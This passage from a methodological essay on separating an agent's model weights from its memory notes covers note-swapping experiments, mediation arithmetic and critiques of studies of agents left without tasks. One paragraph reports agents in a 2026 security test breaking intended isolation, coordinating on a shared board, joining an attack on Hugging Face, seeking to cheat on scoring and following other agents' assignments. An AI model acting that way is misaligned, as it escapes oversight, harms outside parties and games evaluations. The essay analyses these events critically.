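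*Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?* (Goyal and Ray, 2026) used the full crossed design with two small and fairly old models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each model turned 48 invented histories into notes, then answered 160 questions about each history using its own notes and, separately, the other model's. The answers were random codes, so neither model could have known them from training.

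| Reader | Correct with Llama's notes | Correct with Qwen's notes |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 37.6% | 47.5% |
| Qwen | 33.9% | 47.2% |

Accuracy depended mostly on whose notes the model used. Llama gained 9.9 percentage points from switching to Qwen's notes, and Qwen lost 13.3 from switching to Llama's. Researchers need to report the two changes separately, because their average, a loss of only 1.7 points, might suggest that exchanging notes makes little difference.

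This is probably because Qwen's notes contained more. In a preliminary test with a generous length limit, Qwen's notes preserved 85.6% of the evidence needed for the answers, while Llama's preserved 64.5%. A study of motivation could produce the same pattern. If both models continue A's work on moths more often than B's work on bridges, they may find moths more appealing, or A may have left clearer notes about where to resume.

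Quality can't explain everything that transfers. Choi and colleagues also exchanged histories between Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, which are closer in ability, and π for search length was 0.88 in one direction and 0.87 in the other.

With only two models, it is hard to know whether an odd result comes from the writer, the reader or their combination. Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, tried all 81 combinations of nine models. One model wrote every turn of a conversation except the last, and another wrote the last. For each combination they measured the change, Δ, from the reader's score with its own history, and then fitted this equation to the combinations of different models:

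Δ_A→B = μ + α_A + β_B + ε_A,B

Here μ is the average change, α_A is the typical influence of writer A, and β_B is the typical reaction of reader B to other models' histories. The remainder, ε, is specific to the pair or is noise. Without ε, the equation accounted for 70% of the variation when models answered questions about a passage, and 74% when they followed a growing list of instructions.

The pairing therefore seems to matter less than the writer and the reader taken separately. But these percentages are probably too high, because every change for reader B is measured from the same score, the one B got with its own history. If that score was low by chance, B will appear to benefit from all eight other writers, and this will be counted as a trait of B. Measuring the own-history score several times would reduce the problem.

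Readers' reactions also varied between the two tasks, with a correlation of only about 0.2, compared with about 0.6 for writers' influence. A model that copes well with foreign histories when answering questions may not do so on a free day, so studies of free activity have to measure this separately.

### Making the notes comparable

A model may respond differently to another model's notes because of their style, their quality or the name on them. One remedy, as with partial stores, is to have a single model rewrite all the notes, ideally one that is neither a writer nor a reader. Choi and colleagues came close to this by having Qwen3.5-27B write all the summaries. But Qwen3.5-27B was also one of the writers and readers, so whenever it was the reader, the summaries were in its own style.

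Rewriting can itself damage notes. Goyal and Ray had each model rewrite the other's notes in its own style, and accuracy didn't improve in either direction. But when Llama did the rewriting, it dropped exact identifiers in 46% of its rewrites, and the rewriting covered only 42% of the intended notes. Style may therefore matter more than their test suggests. Before using rewritten notes, a researcher should list the facts, gaps and plans in each original and check that the rewrite keeps them all and adds nothing.

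Rewriting also can't restore what the first writer left out. To make two stores equally useful, the researcher can cut both down to the same number of finished pages, open questions and next steps, or have the writers fill in a fixed form. When Goyal and Ray's models stored facts under fixed headings, exchanging the stores changed accuracy by only 0.04 percentage points on average. But Goyal and Ray had designed the headings to suit their invented histories. A form for free activity would need more care, because a heading such as "next step" could lead a model to invent a plan, as it can in a summarizing prompt.

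The name on the notes is easier to control. As with summaries, every copy should see the same introductory line. Researchers can measure how much the name matters by running a separate fork that credits the same notes to another agent.

Finally, each writer should contribute several stores from independent runs. Model A has no memory outside its store, so notes from a different run of A should seem as familiar to it as its own. Exchanging stores between two agents that both run on A shows how much a different history changes behavior when the same model wrote both. If A drops another A agent's bridges as often as it drops B's, then B's authorship doesn't explain why A drops them.

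## Calculating what belongs to the model and what to its memory

Exchanging notes between two models produces a small table of rates, which can be analysed with simple arithmetic. In this invented example, a researcher runs models A and B many times, starting each run with an empty store. The researcher keeps 40 stores from runs in which A spent ten days on moths and 40 from runs in which B spent ten days on bridges. A new copy of each model then reads each store, and another 40 copies of each model start with an empty store. The table gives the share of copies in each group that spend their next session on a moth catalogue.

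| Reader | A's moth notes | B's bridge notes | Empty store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.30 |
| Model B | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

Replacing B's notes with A's raises the rate by 0.55 when A is the reader and by 0.60 when B is. The average effect of the notes is:

[(0.90 − 0.35) + (0.75 − 0.15)] / 2 = 0.575

The average effect of the model compares the two readers of the same notes:

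[(0.90 − 0.75) + (0.35 − 0.15)] / 2 = 0.175

The interaction is the difference between the effects of the notes on the two models:

(0.90 − 0.35) − (0.75 − 0.15) = −0.05

So the notes change A's behavior slightly less than B's. The normalized shift, the measure that Choi and colleagues used for habits, gives the distance B moves toward A when it reads A's notes:

(0.75 − 0.15) / (0.90 − 0.15) = 0.80

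In the other direction, A moves 0.55 / 0.75, or 73% of the way toward B.

If the copies are independent, the 95% interval is about 0.45 to 0.70 for the effect of the notes, 0.05 to 0.30 for the effect of the model, and −0.30 to 0.20 for the interaction. The last interval includes zero, so the data can't show whether the two models respond differently to notes. The interaction has twice the standard error of either effect, so measuring it as precisely would take four times as many runs.

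Because both models read the same stores, the researcher can compare them store by store. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this pairing when two models answer the same questions, because a question that is easy for one is often easy for the other. If the two models' responses to A's notes were correlated at 0.5, pairing would cut the standard error of the 0.15 difference between them from 0.083 to 0.061.

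### The difference without notes

The empty-store column measures fresh choice under this prompt. A picks moths in 12 of 40 runs and B in 4 of 40, a difference of 0.20. The standard error is:

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 40 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 40) = 0.087

The 95% interval is 0.20 ± 1.96 × 0.087, or about 0.03 to 0.37. A's preference for moths could be much stronger than B's or barely stronger. If one more of B's runs had gone to moths, the interval would have reached zero.

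This formula relies on a normal approximation that can fail in small samples. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tests of a single model and found that nominal 95% intervals from 100 questions contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend Bayesian intervals and mention Newcombe's method for the difference between two proportions. Newcombe's method gives 0.02 to 0.37 for the moth data, so the approximation makes little difference here. It would matter more if B had never picked moths, because the formula would then treat B's rate as exactly zero, although 40 runs without moths are compatible with a true rate of up to about 9%.

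Sessions with an empty store are easy to run because they need no ten-day history. Running 400 of them per model would narrow the interval to about 0.15 to 0.25 if the rates stayed the same.

The empty-store column also helps explain the effect of the notes. A's moth notes raise the rate by 0.60 in A and 0.65 in B, while B's bridge notes change it by only 0.05 in each. So nearly all of the 0.575 comes from the moth notes drawing models toward moths, rather than the bridge notes drawing them away. The exchange alone couldn't have separated these two effects.

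If the notes had seemed to have no effect, the researcher would have had to check whether the agents had read them. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, express the effect of a stored memory as the probability of retrieving it multiplied by its effect once retrieved. Notes that raise the rate by 0.60 but reach the context window in only a quarter of runs have a measured effect of 0.15, and notes that never reach it have a measured effect of zero, however persuasive they are. In two benchmarks of long conversations, Behnam and Wang could not estimate the usefulness of 54% and 67% of the memories needed for the answers, because retrieval never selected them. They address this by reserving some places in the context window for notes chosen at random with known probabilities.

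### Why the notes are partly the model's doing

The effect of the notes, 0.575, can't be treated as independent of the models, because the models wrote the notes. Suppose A started a project on moths because its weights favor them, then recorded the project. Its notes would reflect its disposition and also cause later copies to continue the project. Statisticians call such a variable a mediator, because a cause (here, the weights) acts partly through it. If A started the project only because its web search was broken, the same notes would pass on the effect of an accident instead.

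The question of how much of an effect passes through a particular pathway comes from medicine. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) gives the example of how much of the benefit of quitting smoking for the heart comes from something other than lower blood pressure, a question that Robins and Greenland formalized in 1992. Pearl (2013), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, gives definitions that also apply to agents. For the change from model B to model A, each with its own notes, they are:

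- **Total effect:** change both the reader and the notes. 0.90 − 0.15 = 0.75.
- **Direct effect:** change the reader but keep the notes that B wrote. 0.35 − 0.15 = 0.20.
- **Memory-carried effect:** keep B as the reader but supply the notes that A wrote. 0.75 − 0.15 = 0.60.

The normalized shift is the memory-carried effect divided by the total effect, which is why it came to 0.80.

Pearl observes that experiments on people can rarely measure these effects directly, because the same patient would have to both receive and not receive the treatment. The effects are easier to measure in agents, because a researcher can save the notes A wrote and give them to B.

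However, the 0.60 comes from stores that the researcher selected. A picks moths on only 30% of first mornings, so most of its stores would be about something else. Suppose the first pick decides the subject of the whole store, and that notes on any other subject affect the rate of picking moths as B's bridge notes do. Then 30% of A's stores and 10% of B's would be about moths. Averaging over the stores that each model would naturally write gives:

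| Reader | Stores as A writes them | Stores as B writes them |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.515 | 0.405 |
| Model B | 0.330 | 0.210 |

The first entry, for example, is 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.70 × 0.35. The total effect is now 0.305, the direct effect 0.195 and the memory-carried effect 0.12. The direct effect is now the larger of the two, though neither model reads notes differently than before. The exchange compared stores that were all about moths with stores that were all about bridges, which shows how strongly notes can affect a model. The share of the difference between two models that normally comes from their notes also depends on how often the models write different notes.

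An agent may also learn about a past event both from a note and from other sources. In the study of lessons from lucky and unlucky runs, Nakayashiki told the model whether the previous run had succeeded or failed, then sometimes supplied a lesson written as if the opposite had happened. Comparing these cases with ones where the lesson matched the outcome separates the effect of the event from the effect of the note. A study of free activity could similarly pair an accurate log of a bad day with a note written after a good one.

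### Why no single percentage divides the credit

In the exchange, the direct effect of 0.20 and the memory-carried effect of 0.60 add up to 0.80, which is more than the total of 0.75. The difference is the interaction. Both effects are smaller when starting from A instead of B. Changing the reader makes a difference of 0.15 with A's notes, and changing the notes makes a difference of 0.55 with A as the reader. These add up to 0.70, which is less than the total.

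Pearl proves that the two effects add up to the total if the researcher measures one from the starting condition and the other from the final condition. Here, that gives 0.60 + 0.15 or 0.55 + 0.20, so memory's share is either 80% or 73%. The averages, 0.575 and 0.175, also add up to 0.75 and give memory a share of 77%. But that figure depends on a convention of dividing the interaction equally, and the data give no reason to prefer it to the other two.

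A few percentage points hardly matter, but a strong interaction can make the shares meaningless. *Simpson's Paradox in COVID-19 Case Fatality Rates* repeats an example from Pearl and Mackenzie in which a drug activates a protein and the two attack a disease together. The drug cures people, but its direct and indirect effects are both zero because neither the drug nor the protein works alone. Suppose A returns to moths 90% of the time with its own notes, and the rate is 10% for the other three combinations of model and notes. Memory's share is 0% starting from B, because changing only the notes has no effect, and 100% starting from A, because changing only the notes removes the whole effect. The same is true of changing only the model, and the average share of 50% doesn't describe either starting point.

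The transplants by Alisch and colleagues have a milder form of this problem, since the shifts for memory (59%) and persona (53%) add up to 112%.

Reporting the interaction separately avoids having to allocate it. Ikram and VanderWeele (2015), in *A proposed clinical and biological interpretation of mediated interaction*, split a total effect into four parts. Starting from B, the parts in the moth exchange are 0.20 for the direct effect, 0.60 for pure mediation, −0.05 for mediated interaction, and zero for interaction that would occur even if changing the model left the notes unchanged. Their example of pure mediation is radiation, which can damage the reproductive organs and cause infertility long after the exposure ends. Their example of mediated interaction is acid reflux, which inflames the esophagus. In their simplified account, the inflammation heals unless the reflux continues, so it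 leads to cancer only in combination with reflux.

Notes about moths might draw any model that reads them to moths, like the radiation damage, or only a model already inclined toward moths, like the inflammation. The second kind would be better evidence of a disposition in the model reading them. In the invented data, B follows A's notes about as readily as A does, so the notes are much closer to the first kind.

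The size of each share also depends on which models and notes the researcher compares. Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, varied five parts of an agent's configuration on scientific tasks, including the model, the time limit and the information supplied. Information had a larger effect than the model. But the information ranged from no help to a full recipe, while the models were three sizes from one family, so a wider range of models might have changed which effect was larger. Some interactions were also large enough to reverse an effect. More time lowered the scores of the small and medium models but raised those of the large one, so an average effect of time would have been misleading for all three.

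Researchers should therefore publish the rate and number of runs for every combination. Readers can use these rates to calculate whichever contrast matches the claim they care about, but they can't recover the rates from a percentage.

### Tracing two pathways through a conversation

*When Errors Become Memories* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured two ways a false claim can affect an assistant's later answers in simulated conversations, and how the two interact. The claim can enter the assistant's memory, or it can influence the user's next question, which another model writes. At the third of 15 turns, the researchers used two versions of the assistant's answer that differed in one claim, correct in one and false in the other. They gave the false version to the memory, to the model writing the user's questions, to both or to neither. These four conditions allow the same calculation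 as the four combinations of models and notes.

In Qwen2.5-7B and OLMo3-7B, two small and fairly old assistants, the false claim appeared in later answers much more often with both pathways open than with neither. The increase was 58 percentage points in Qwen and 64 in OLMo one turn after the error, and 4 and 7 points after twelve turns. Asking directly about the fact revealed the error more often, with increases of 94 and 77 points after one turn. An agent can therefore keep a false belief available without mentioning it. Similarly, a moth agent that spends one morning on chess may still return to moths if given the choice in a fork.

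Memory generally had a larger and longer-lasting effect than later questions. The interaction between the two was mostly negative or near zero, perhaps because once an error has arrived through one pathway, the other can add little. The comparison somewhat favors memory because the researchers kept only conversations in which the false claim had entered the memory (125 of 144 for Qwen and 120 for OLMo).

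The role of each pathway also varied with the kind of information. In Qwen, errors about the user's preferences lasted longest and depended more on memory, while errors about plans and routines depended more on later questions. In OLMo, errors about plans lasted longest, and both pathways sustained them. In both models, false preferences persisted mainly in memory, while false plans also changed the conversation. This may be because a plan gives the user something to ask about next. Each kind of information had at most 24 conversations per model, so these differences are tentative.

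These were facts about a user, not the agent's own aims. If aims behave similarly, deleting the note "I like moths" might remove most of its influence, while deleting "finish the moth key on Thursday" might leave files and messages that the plan had already produced. A free-day agent often has no user asking questions, so its second pathway would run through its files or other agents.

Xiao and colleagues also tried repairing the error in Qwen, shortly before the third turn after it occurred. Restoring only the correct conversation reduced the remaining effect by 27.5%, restoring only the memory reduced it by 70.2%, and restoring both reduced it by 98.3%. The first two figures add up to 97.7%, so the two repairs hardly interacted, and each figure is approximately that repair's share of the combined reduction. A reduction close to 100% is expected when both are restored, because this puts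 the assistant back almost exactly where it would have been without the error.

### Why runs count and sessions don't

If each of the 40 runs in one cell continued for ten sessions, the researcher would have 400 sessions. Treating them as 400 separate pieces of evidence would be a mistake, because sessions in the same run share notes. A standard correction uses the within-run correlation, ρ. It is 0 if sessions in one run are no more alike than sessions from different runs, and 1 if every session in a run has the same outcome. With n sessions per run and N sessions altogether, the effective sample size is:

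N / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

For a correlation of 0.5, this is 400 / (1 + 9 × 0.5), or about 73, and for a correlation of 1 it is 40.

Longer runs don't solve the problem, because the information in one run approaches a limit of 1/ρ independent sessions as n grows. At a correlation of 0.5, even an endless run provides no more information than two independent sessions. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found the same kind of limit when models rated the same items repeatedly. On one benchmark, ten ratings of an item provided as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings.

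The correction can be large in ordinary studies too. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Google's Gemini models, collected 8,830 responses to 350 prompts. Responses to the same prompt had a correlation of only 0.171, but each prompt had about 25 responses, so the effective sample size was about 1,716. The published intervals were too narrow by a factor of about 2.3, although the main effects kept their direction after correction. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every row of one dataset separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Treating related data points as independent doesn't change the estimated effect, but it makes chance seem a much less plausible explanation than it is.

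The simplest safeguard is to reduce each run to one number, such as the share of its sessions spent on moths, and compare those numbers. Choi and colleagues similarly averaged within each sequence of tasks before averaging across sequences. More elaborate corrections work only with enough runs. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a standard minimum of about 50 independent groups, below which a common correction tends to understate uncertainty.

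The same reasoning applies to stores. If the 40 copies of B had read only four of A's stores, with ten copies reading each, and results from copies with the same store had a correlation of 0.5, the 40 copies would give about as much information as seven independent ones.

Runs from an identical starting point still differ. Wiedmann and colleagues found that, among runs that made a genuine attempt, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found that repeated runs usually diverge within the first few tokens, and that small differences can grow into different strategies with opposite outcomes. This happened even with the models' deliberate randomness turned off.

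### Persistence within a run and agreement between runs

The within-run correlation also connects two measures that are easy to confuse. Let S be the probability that two sessions from the same run match, meaning that both are about moths or both are about something else. Let D be the same probability for two sessions from different runs. Then:

ρ = (S − D) / (1 − D)

S measures persistence, and D measures agreement between runs. The correlation is the part of the persistence that agreement can't account for, as a share of the most it could be. Two hypothetical agents show why both measures are necessary:

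| Agent | Sessions on moths | S, same run | D, different runs | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly prefers moths, ignores its notes | 95% | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0 |
| Picks moths less often, usually follows its notes | 30% | 0.916 | 0.58 | 0.8 |

The second agent is slightly more persistent than the first, but its runs agree much less. Its persistence comes mostly from whatever each run happened to start with, as when an agent's notes keep it on a random first choice. Comparing exact topics would also lower the 0.58, because a session on bridges and a session on tides currently count as a match.

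Memory can consistently make agents more persistent without making them agree about what to do. *mini-psych-agent* (2026) tested agents in psychological experiments with and without a record of their earlier choices. With memory, they became more likely than people to repeat previous decisions, and the overall effect of memory had the same sign in all five repetitions.

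## Judging studies of agents left without a task

Studies of agents left without a task usually report that an agent keeps at one activity for a whole run, or that separate runs of the same model turn out alike. *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (Szeider, 2025) reports both, and its experiment is simple enough to check step by step.

Szeider gave free time to six leading models of 2025, all now old: GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI. Each model had three runs of ten cycles. During each cycle, the agent could use a memory store and message a human operator, who replied but usually didn't start a conversation. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a private note to itself, and the scaffold began the next cycle with that note and the full history. In the system prompt, Szeider described the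 agent as "designed for continuous exploration" and free to do what it wanted.

Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In systematic production, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. For example, one o3 agent designed an algorithm inspired by ants. In methodological self-inquiry, the agent experimented on itself. One Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, got it wrong, and recorded the failure as an exciting discovery. In recursive conceptualization, the agent philosophized about its nature. One Opus agent decided that its identity was more like a jazz improvisation than a ship.

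| Model | Systematic production | Methodological self-inquiry | Recursive conceptualization |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| All runs | 7 | 4 | 7 |

### What agreement between runs supports

Runs of the same model matched in 11 of 18 pairs (61%), while runs of different models matched in 37 of 135 (27%). If the model made no difference, the two rates would be about the same. Shuffling the 18 results among the models at random would produce at least 11 same-model matches only about 1.2% of the time. This is decent evidence that the models differ in how they use free time under this prompt.

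The evidence about any single model is much weaker. Szeider describes GPT-5, o3 and Opus as deterministic because all three runs of each matched. But a model that shows a pattern in only 29% of runs would show it in all three runs about once in forty tries.

The matches may also overstate how consistent the models are. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each token, between 0 and 0.2. At such low settings a model mostly picks the most likely token, so its runs will tend to resemble each other more than at a higher setting, though Grok still produced all three patterns at a temperature of 0. Szeider also defined the patterns after seeing the runs. A fairer test would apply them to new runs, with judges who don't know which model produced each run.

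The patterns describe how agents spend their time, not which subjects they work on. One GPT-5 agent refined a series of artifacts, and another built a system for managing personal knowledge. Even perfect agreement between such runs wouldn't show that a model is interested in ants or any other particular subject.

The setup probably explains some of the behavior too. In Szeider's runs, Claude Sonnet 4 studied or philosophized about itself. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) gave the same model folders of invented public-service records, such as a city's budget proposals, and prompts like "Do what you want." Sonnet 4 typically read each file once, wrote one summary and stopped. It produced a document or set itself a task in 32.2% of 180 runs, but in only 10.7% of 75 runs in a nearly empty folder.

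Across the ten models that Kozachek and Srivastava tested, 80.3% of runs without a task ended at the turn or time limit with no file written. In about a third of runs, the agent stated that it needed an instruction, although it had no way to ask for one. Szeider's agents could hardly have behaved like this, because the scaffold started a new cycle whatever they did and the system prompt required them to "proactively choose what to explore".

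Still, Kozachek and Srivastava found larger differences between models than between prompts. The share of runs in which a model produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, both small models. Models ranked similarly on this measure in the two environments (rank correlation 0.79), which makes this better evidence than Szeider's that the weights matter. It is not evidence of interests, since 64% of the Apertus runs that produced a file produced only boilerplate.

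An informal test also suggests that an agent's choices can follow a pattern even without memory of earlier runs. In *Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, Ou (2026) repeatedly gave Claude a clean computer and no goal, expecting its choices to be random, and found that they weren't. Each run began in a fresh environment, so notes from earlier runs can't explain the result, but the prompt or the computer still could.

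### Projects inside a run

The o3 agent's ant project looks like sustained interest. The agent chose ant colonies in its first two cycles, and by the fifth it had invented a "negative pheromone" that marks routes to avoid. It then analyzed the mathematics, designed an experiment, wrote code it couldn't run, and found four bugs by tracing through it.

But the agent began every cycle after the first with the full record of earlier cycles, its note to itself and its memory store. Late in the run, it also gave itself a three-cycle timeline for the experiment. A model with no particular interest in ants could follow that timeline as easily as the moth agent follows "continue the catalogue". The project is evidence that the whole system can continue work from one cycle to the next, but not that o3 would return to ants without the record.

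The scaffold also encouraged planning, because it passed each cycle's output to the next through a template for reflection and planning. Szeider found loops of reflection and planning in every run and suggests that they may be fundamental to agents of this kind. Such a template would produce these loops in almost any capable model, so a researcher would have to remove it to find out whether the loops are spontaneous.

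Deleting the memory store wouldn't have been enough to test for lasting interest, because the full history would still have contained a record of the project. For a claim about models, the effective sample size is at most 18, the number of runs.

Missing notes can make an agent look persistent as well. In *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025) had an agent set its own tasks over many runs. The agent used Qwen3-4B, a very small model, and kept its long-term memory in a file. Sometimes it forgot to record a finished task, or recorded the result without the task, and then set itself the same task again. An observer could have mistaken this repetition for devotion to the task. When the researchers encouraged the agent to store the task, the action and the outcome together, its tasks became more varied.

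Repeating a task for this reason is close to choosing it afresh, so it may show that the model favors the task under that prompt. The agent's other choices included a calculator, a password generator and a leap-year checker. Nachkov and colleagues plausibly attribute these choices to how common such tasks are in training data. But that explanation wouldn't rule out a disposition to choose them, since a model's dispositions come from training too.

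Nachkov and colleagues also encouraged curiosity in the system prompt. Without this encouragement, the agent didn't explore its files, and with it, the agent often got stuck rereading the same ones. So the exploration can't count as the model's own curiosity. The study is qualitative and covers one model, so it is more useful for showing what can go wrong than for measuring how often it does.

Using an agent's notes as the record of what it did can also mislead researchers. *Is this machine playing?* placed 13 agents running on Claude Code on a virtual island for 30 hours and extracted their activities from their memory files. Five agents running on OpenAI's Codex and five on Kimi Code showed a much narrower range of activities. However, the Codex agents' memory grew more slowly, and an agent that writes less down will seem to have done less. A timeline of the runs shows the Codex agents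 spending more time resting or in their workspace, so the difference probably isn't only in the notes. But each model came with its own programming agent, so the comparison can't separate the effects of the weights from those of the scaffold.

### Replies from people and other agents

An agent's ideas may come from whoever answers its messages. In Szeider's runs, Sonnet 4 sent the operator an average of 8.3 messages per run, while o3 sent 0.7. One Opus agent asked the operator about the "win condition" of their exchange. The operator replied that the game wasn't infinite, "since I'm mortal", and the agent then wrote about how finitude creates meaning. A Gemini agent asked what it was for, and the operator replied that it was there to investigate whatever interested it. These replies were included in the agent's history in every later cycle.

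In a later set of 18 runs, the same models could not message the operator. None of these runs showed methodological self-inquiry, but the other two patterns appeared again, so this set partly replicated the original findings. If messaging made no difference, all four self-inquiry runs would fall among the original 18 by chance about 5% of the time. This suggests, but does not prove, that self-inquiry depends on having someone to message.

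A message can also influence an agent long after it arrives. *OpenLife* (2026) followed six agents on Discord and counted a message as spontaneous if nobody had written in the previous 15 minutes. Spontaneous messages came to dominate. But if an agent saved a remark in its memory and replied the next day, the reply would count as spontaneous under this rule. The prompt's framing had also changed from the default, which described a personal assistant with no independent goals, so some of the growth could have come from the new framing.

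Motives are even harder to infer when agents read one another's messages. In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another communicated on a shared message board during a security test, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the outside evaluator METR, examined their reasoning. Among 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about how the test was scored, 25 had an assignment from another agent and 21 wanted to help their peers. METR did not have time to check these classifications carefully. Even if they are right, the 97 aren't independent evidence of what the model wants, because the agents read a board where others were already proposing goals and assigning work. METR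 notes that agents may have taken such messages as instructions, and one agent cited its peers' participation among its reasons for continuing. But many agents were looking for ways to cheat before they found the board, so its influence can't explain everything. To separate the motives an agent brought from those it picked up, investigators would need to copy it just before it first read the board, then run the copies in a sealed environment, showing some the real messages and others neutral ones.

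### Notes about who the agent is

An agent's memory can describe a persona as well as a project. In *What Happens When You Leave an AI Alone?*, Strix, an AI assistant that Tim Kellogg runs, describes how the two of them tested the effect of such notes on a model that has only its own output to respond to. They told GPT-4o-mini to follow its curiosity for 30 rounds. The model "collapsed" into repetition at a rate of 47% without notes and 34% with notes describing a persona. They then compared 651 lines of another agent's real memory with an invented four-line persona. Both gave rates of about 47–49%, though the model's philosophical musings went in different directions.

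These are a practitioner's informal experiments, and the second weakens the first, because with either set of notes the model collapsed about as often as it had with no notes. The real and invented notes also differed in length and subject, so their similar collapse rates don't show that authenticity is irrelevant. Kellogg reasonably objected that identity notes might help simply by adding text, but testing that would require neutral notes of the same length.

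The follow-up, Strix's *The Boredom Experiments*, gives further reasons for caution. It describes the 47% as both a rate of collapse and an average similarity between consecutive outputs, which are different measures. It also reports that an earlier conclusion about model architecture reversed in a cleaner comparison, and that a test of whether reasoning prevents repetition had only three runs per condition. The claim that notes about identity affect where a model's thoughts drift is therefore best treated as a reasonable hypothesis.

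Repetition is a poor measure of motivation. Strix measured repetition mainly by the word overlap between consecutive outputs. An agent that describes hawk moths all morning would score high whether it was absorbed in its work or stuck.

Szeider came closer to a proper exchange of histories. After the tenth cycle, each of the six models continued all 18 histories and rated its own experience from 1, for none, to 10, for something comparable to a human's. Grok rated itself 1 when continuing its own histories and 9.3 when continuing Sonnet's. In the published averages, the model giving the rating accounts for about 49% of the variation, the history for 29%, and the particular combination of the two or chance for the rest. So a model's reports about itself can depend a good deal on whose history it continues. But no model had to choose what to do next, so the exchange can't show whether the ant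 project would have continued under a different model.

Statements of interest that an agent writes in its notes deserve similar caution. In *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2026) describes agents that faced an impossible task and had a tool that did nothing except report that it had reset their state. After using it, they rated their situation 1.17 points less aversive on a seven-point scale. A tool with a neutral description had little effect. An agent that writes of a "sense of accomplishment" may likewise be responding to the wording in its context.

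### A stronger follow-up

A better study could keep Szeider's basic idea and remove the things that make the results hard to interpret. With two models, it would go like this:

1. Choose the claim, the main outcome and the rules for classifying subjects before running anything.
2. Write two prompts that offer free time in different words, without mentioning exploration or projects. Drop the planning template and the operator, and let the agent stop whenever it likes. Use files that only the agent can change, as Kozachek and Srivastava did, so that no outside event can prompt an action.
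3. Start each model 400 times with an empty store under each prompt, and record the first subject it picks. This measures fresh choice.
4. Under one of the prompts, run 40 independent histories of ten sessions for each model. Begin every session with a new context window, so that only the memory store and the agent's files carry over, and save both at the end.
5. Fork every history into five copies: one with its store untouched, one with the same store removed and put back, one with an empty store, one with neutral notes and one with notes that favor another subject. Remove or match the project files as well, so that a half-finished catalogue doesn't give the answer away. Give a sixth copy, running on the other model, the untouched store and files.
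6. Give a seventh copy an unrelated job for one session and then a free session. Its store should contain matched notes on its own project and on an equally advanced project that the researcher assigned.
7. Have judges who don't know the model or the condition classify each choice, and count each history once per condition.

This adds up to 3,040 sessions, about 17 times as many as the 180 cycles in Szeider's experiment. More than half are single sessions with an empty store, which are cheap. A researcher short of money should shorten the histories before reducing their number. Alisch and colleagues could detect friendships that arose by chance because they ran ten repeated worlds instead of one longer one.

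The researcher should also finish all the stages quickly, because a model can become unavailable partway through. Kozachek and Srivastava had to use Claude Sonnet 4.5 in their last set of runs because their provider no longer offered Sonnet 4. If a researcher lost access to a model mid-study, they could still read the saved histories but could not fork the original agent.

### Which claims the evidence permits

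The claims below assume enough independent runs to make chance an unlikely explanation, and controls for the side effects of replacing notes.

| Evidence | Claim it permits | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One agent with memory works on moths for ten sessions | This system can sustain a moth project | Whether the model would choose moths again without the notes |
| Independent runs of one model show the same style of activity, as with GPT-5 and o3 | The model tends to use free time this way with that prompt and scaffold | Whether it favors any subject, and whether the tendency survives a new prompt |
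| The model often picks moths with an empty store under one prompt | The model prefers moths under that prompt | Whether the wording or the tools suggested moths |
| It does so across varied prompts and tools | The weights favor moths over that range of settings | Whether it would return to a moth project after an interruption |
| Copies continue the moths with their own notes but not with neutral or empty stores | The project depends on the content of the notes | Whether the plan, the facts or the know-how matters |
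| Copies take up whatever subject their notes describe | Notes can determine what this model works on | Whether it has a weaker preference that the notes override |
| Copies leave other subjects for moths despite their notes, but follow notes about subjects they have no preference between | The weights favor moths strongly enough to overcome some notes | How strong a note it would take to override the preference |
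| After an interruption, copies choose their own project over an equally well-documented assigned one | The system has a lasting preference for its own project | Whether the preference comes from the weights, the notes or the label "mine" |
| The agent writes that it finds moths fascinating | The model produces such statements in that context | Whether its choices agree with them |
| Agents that read one another's messages pursue the same aim | The group converged on that aim | Which agents, if any, would have pursued it alone |
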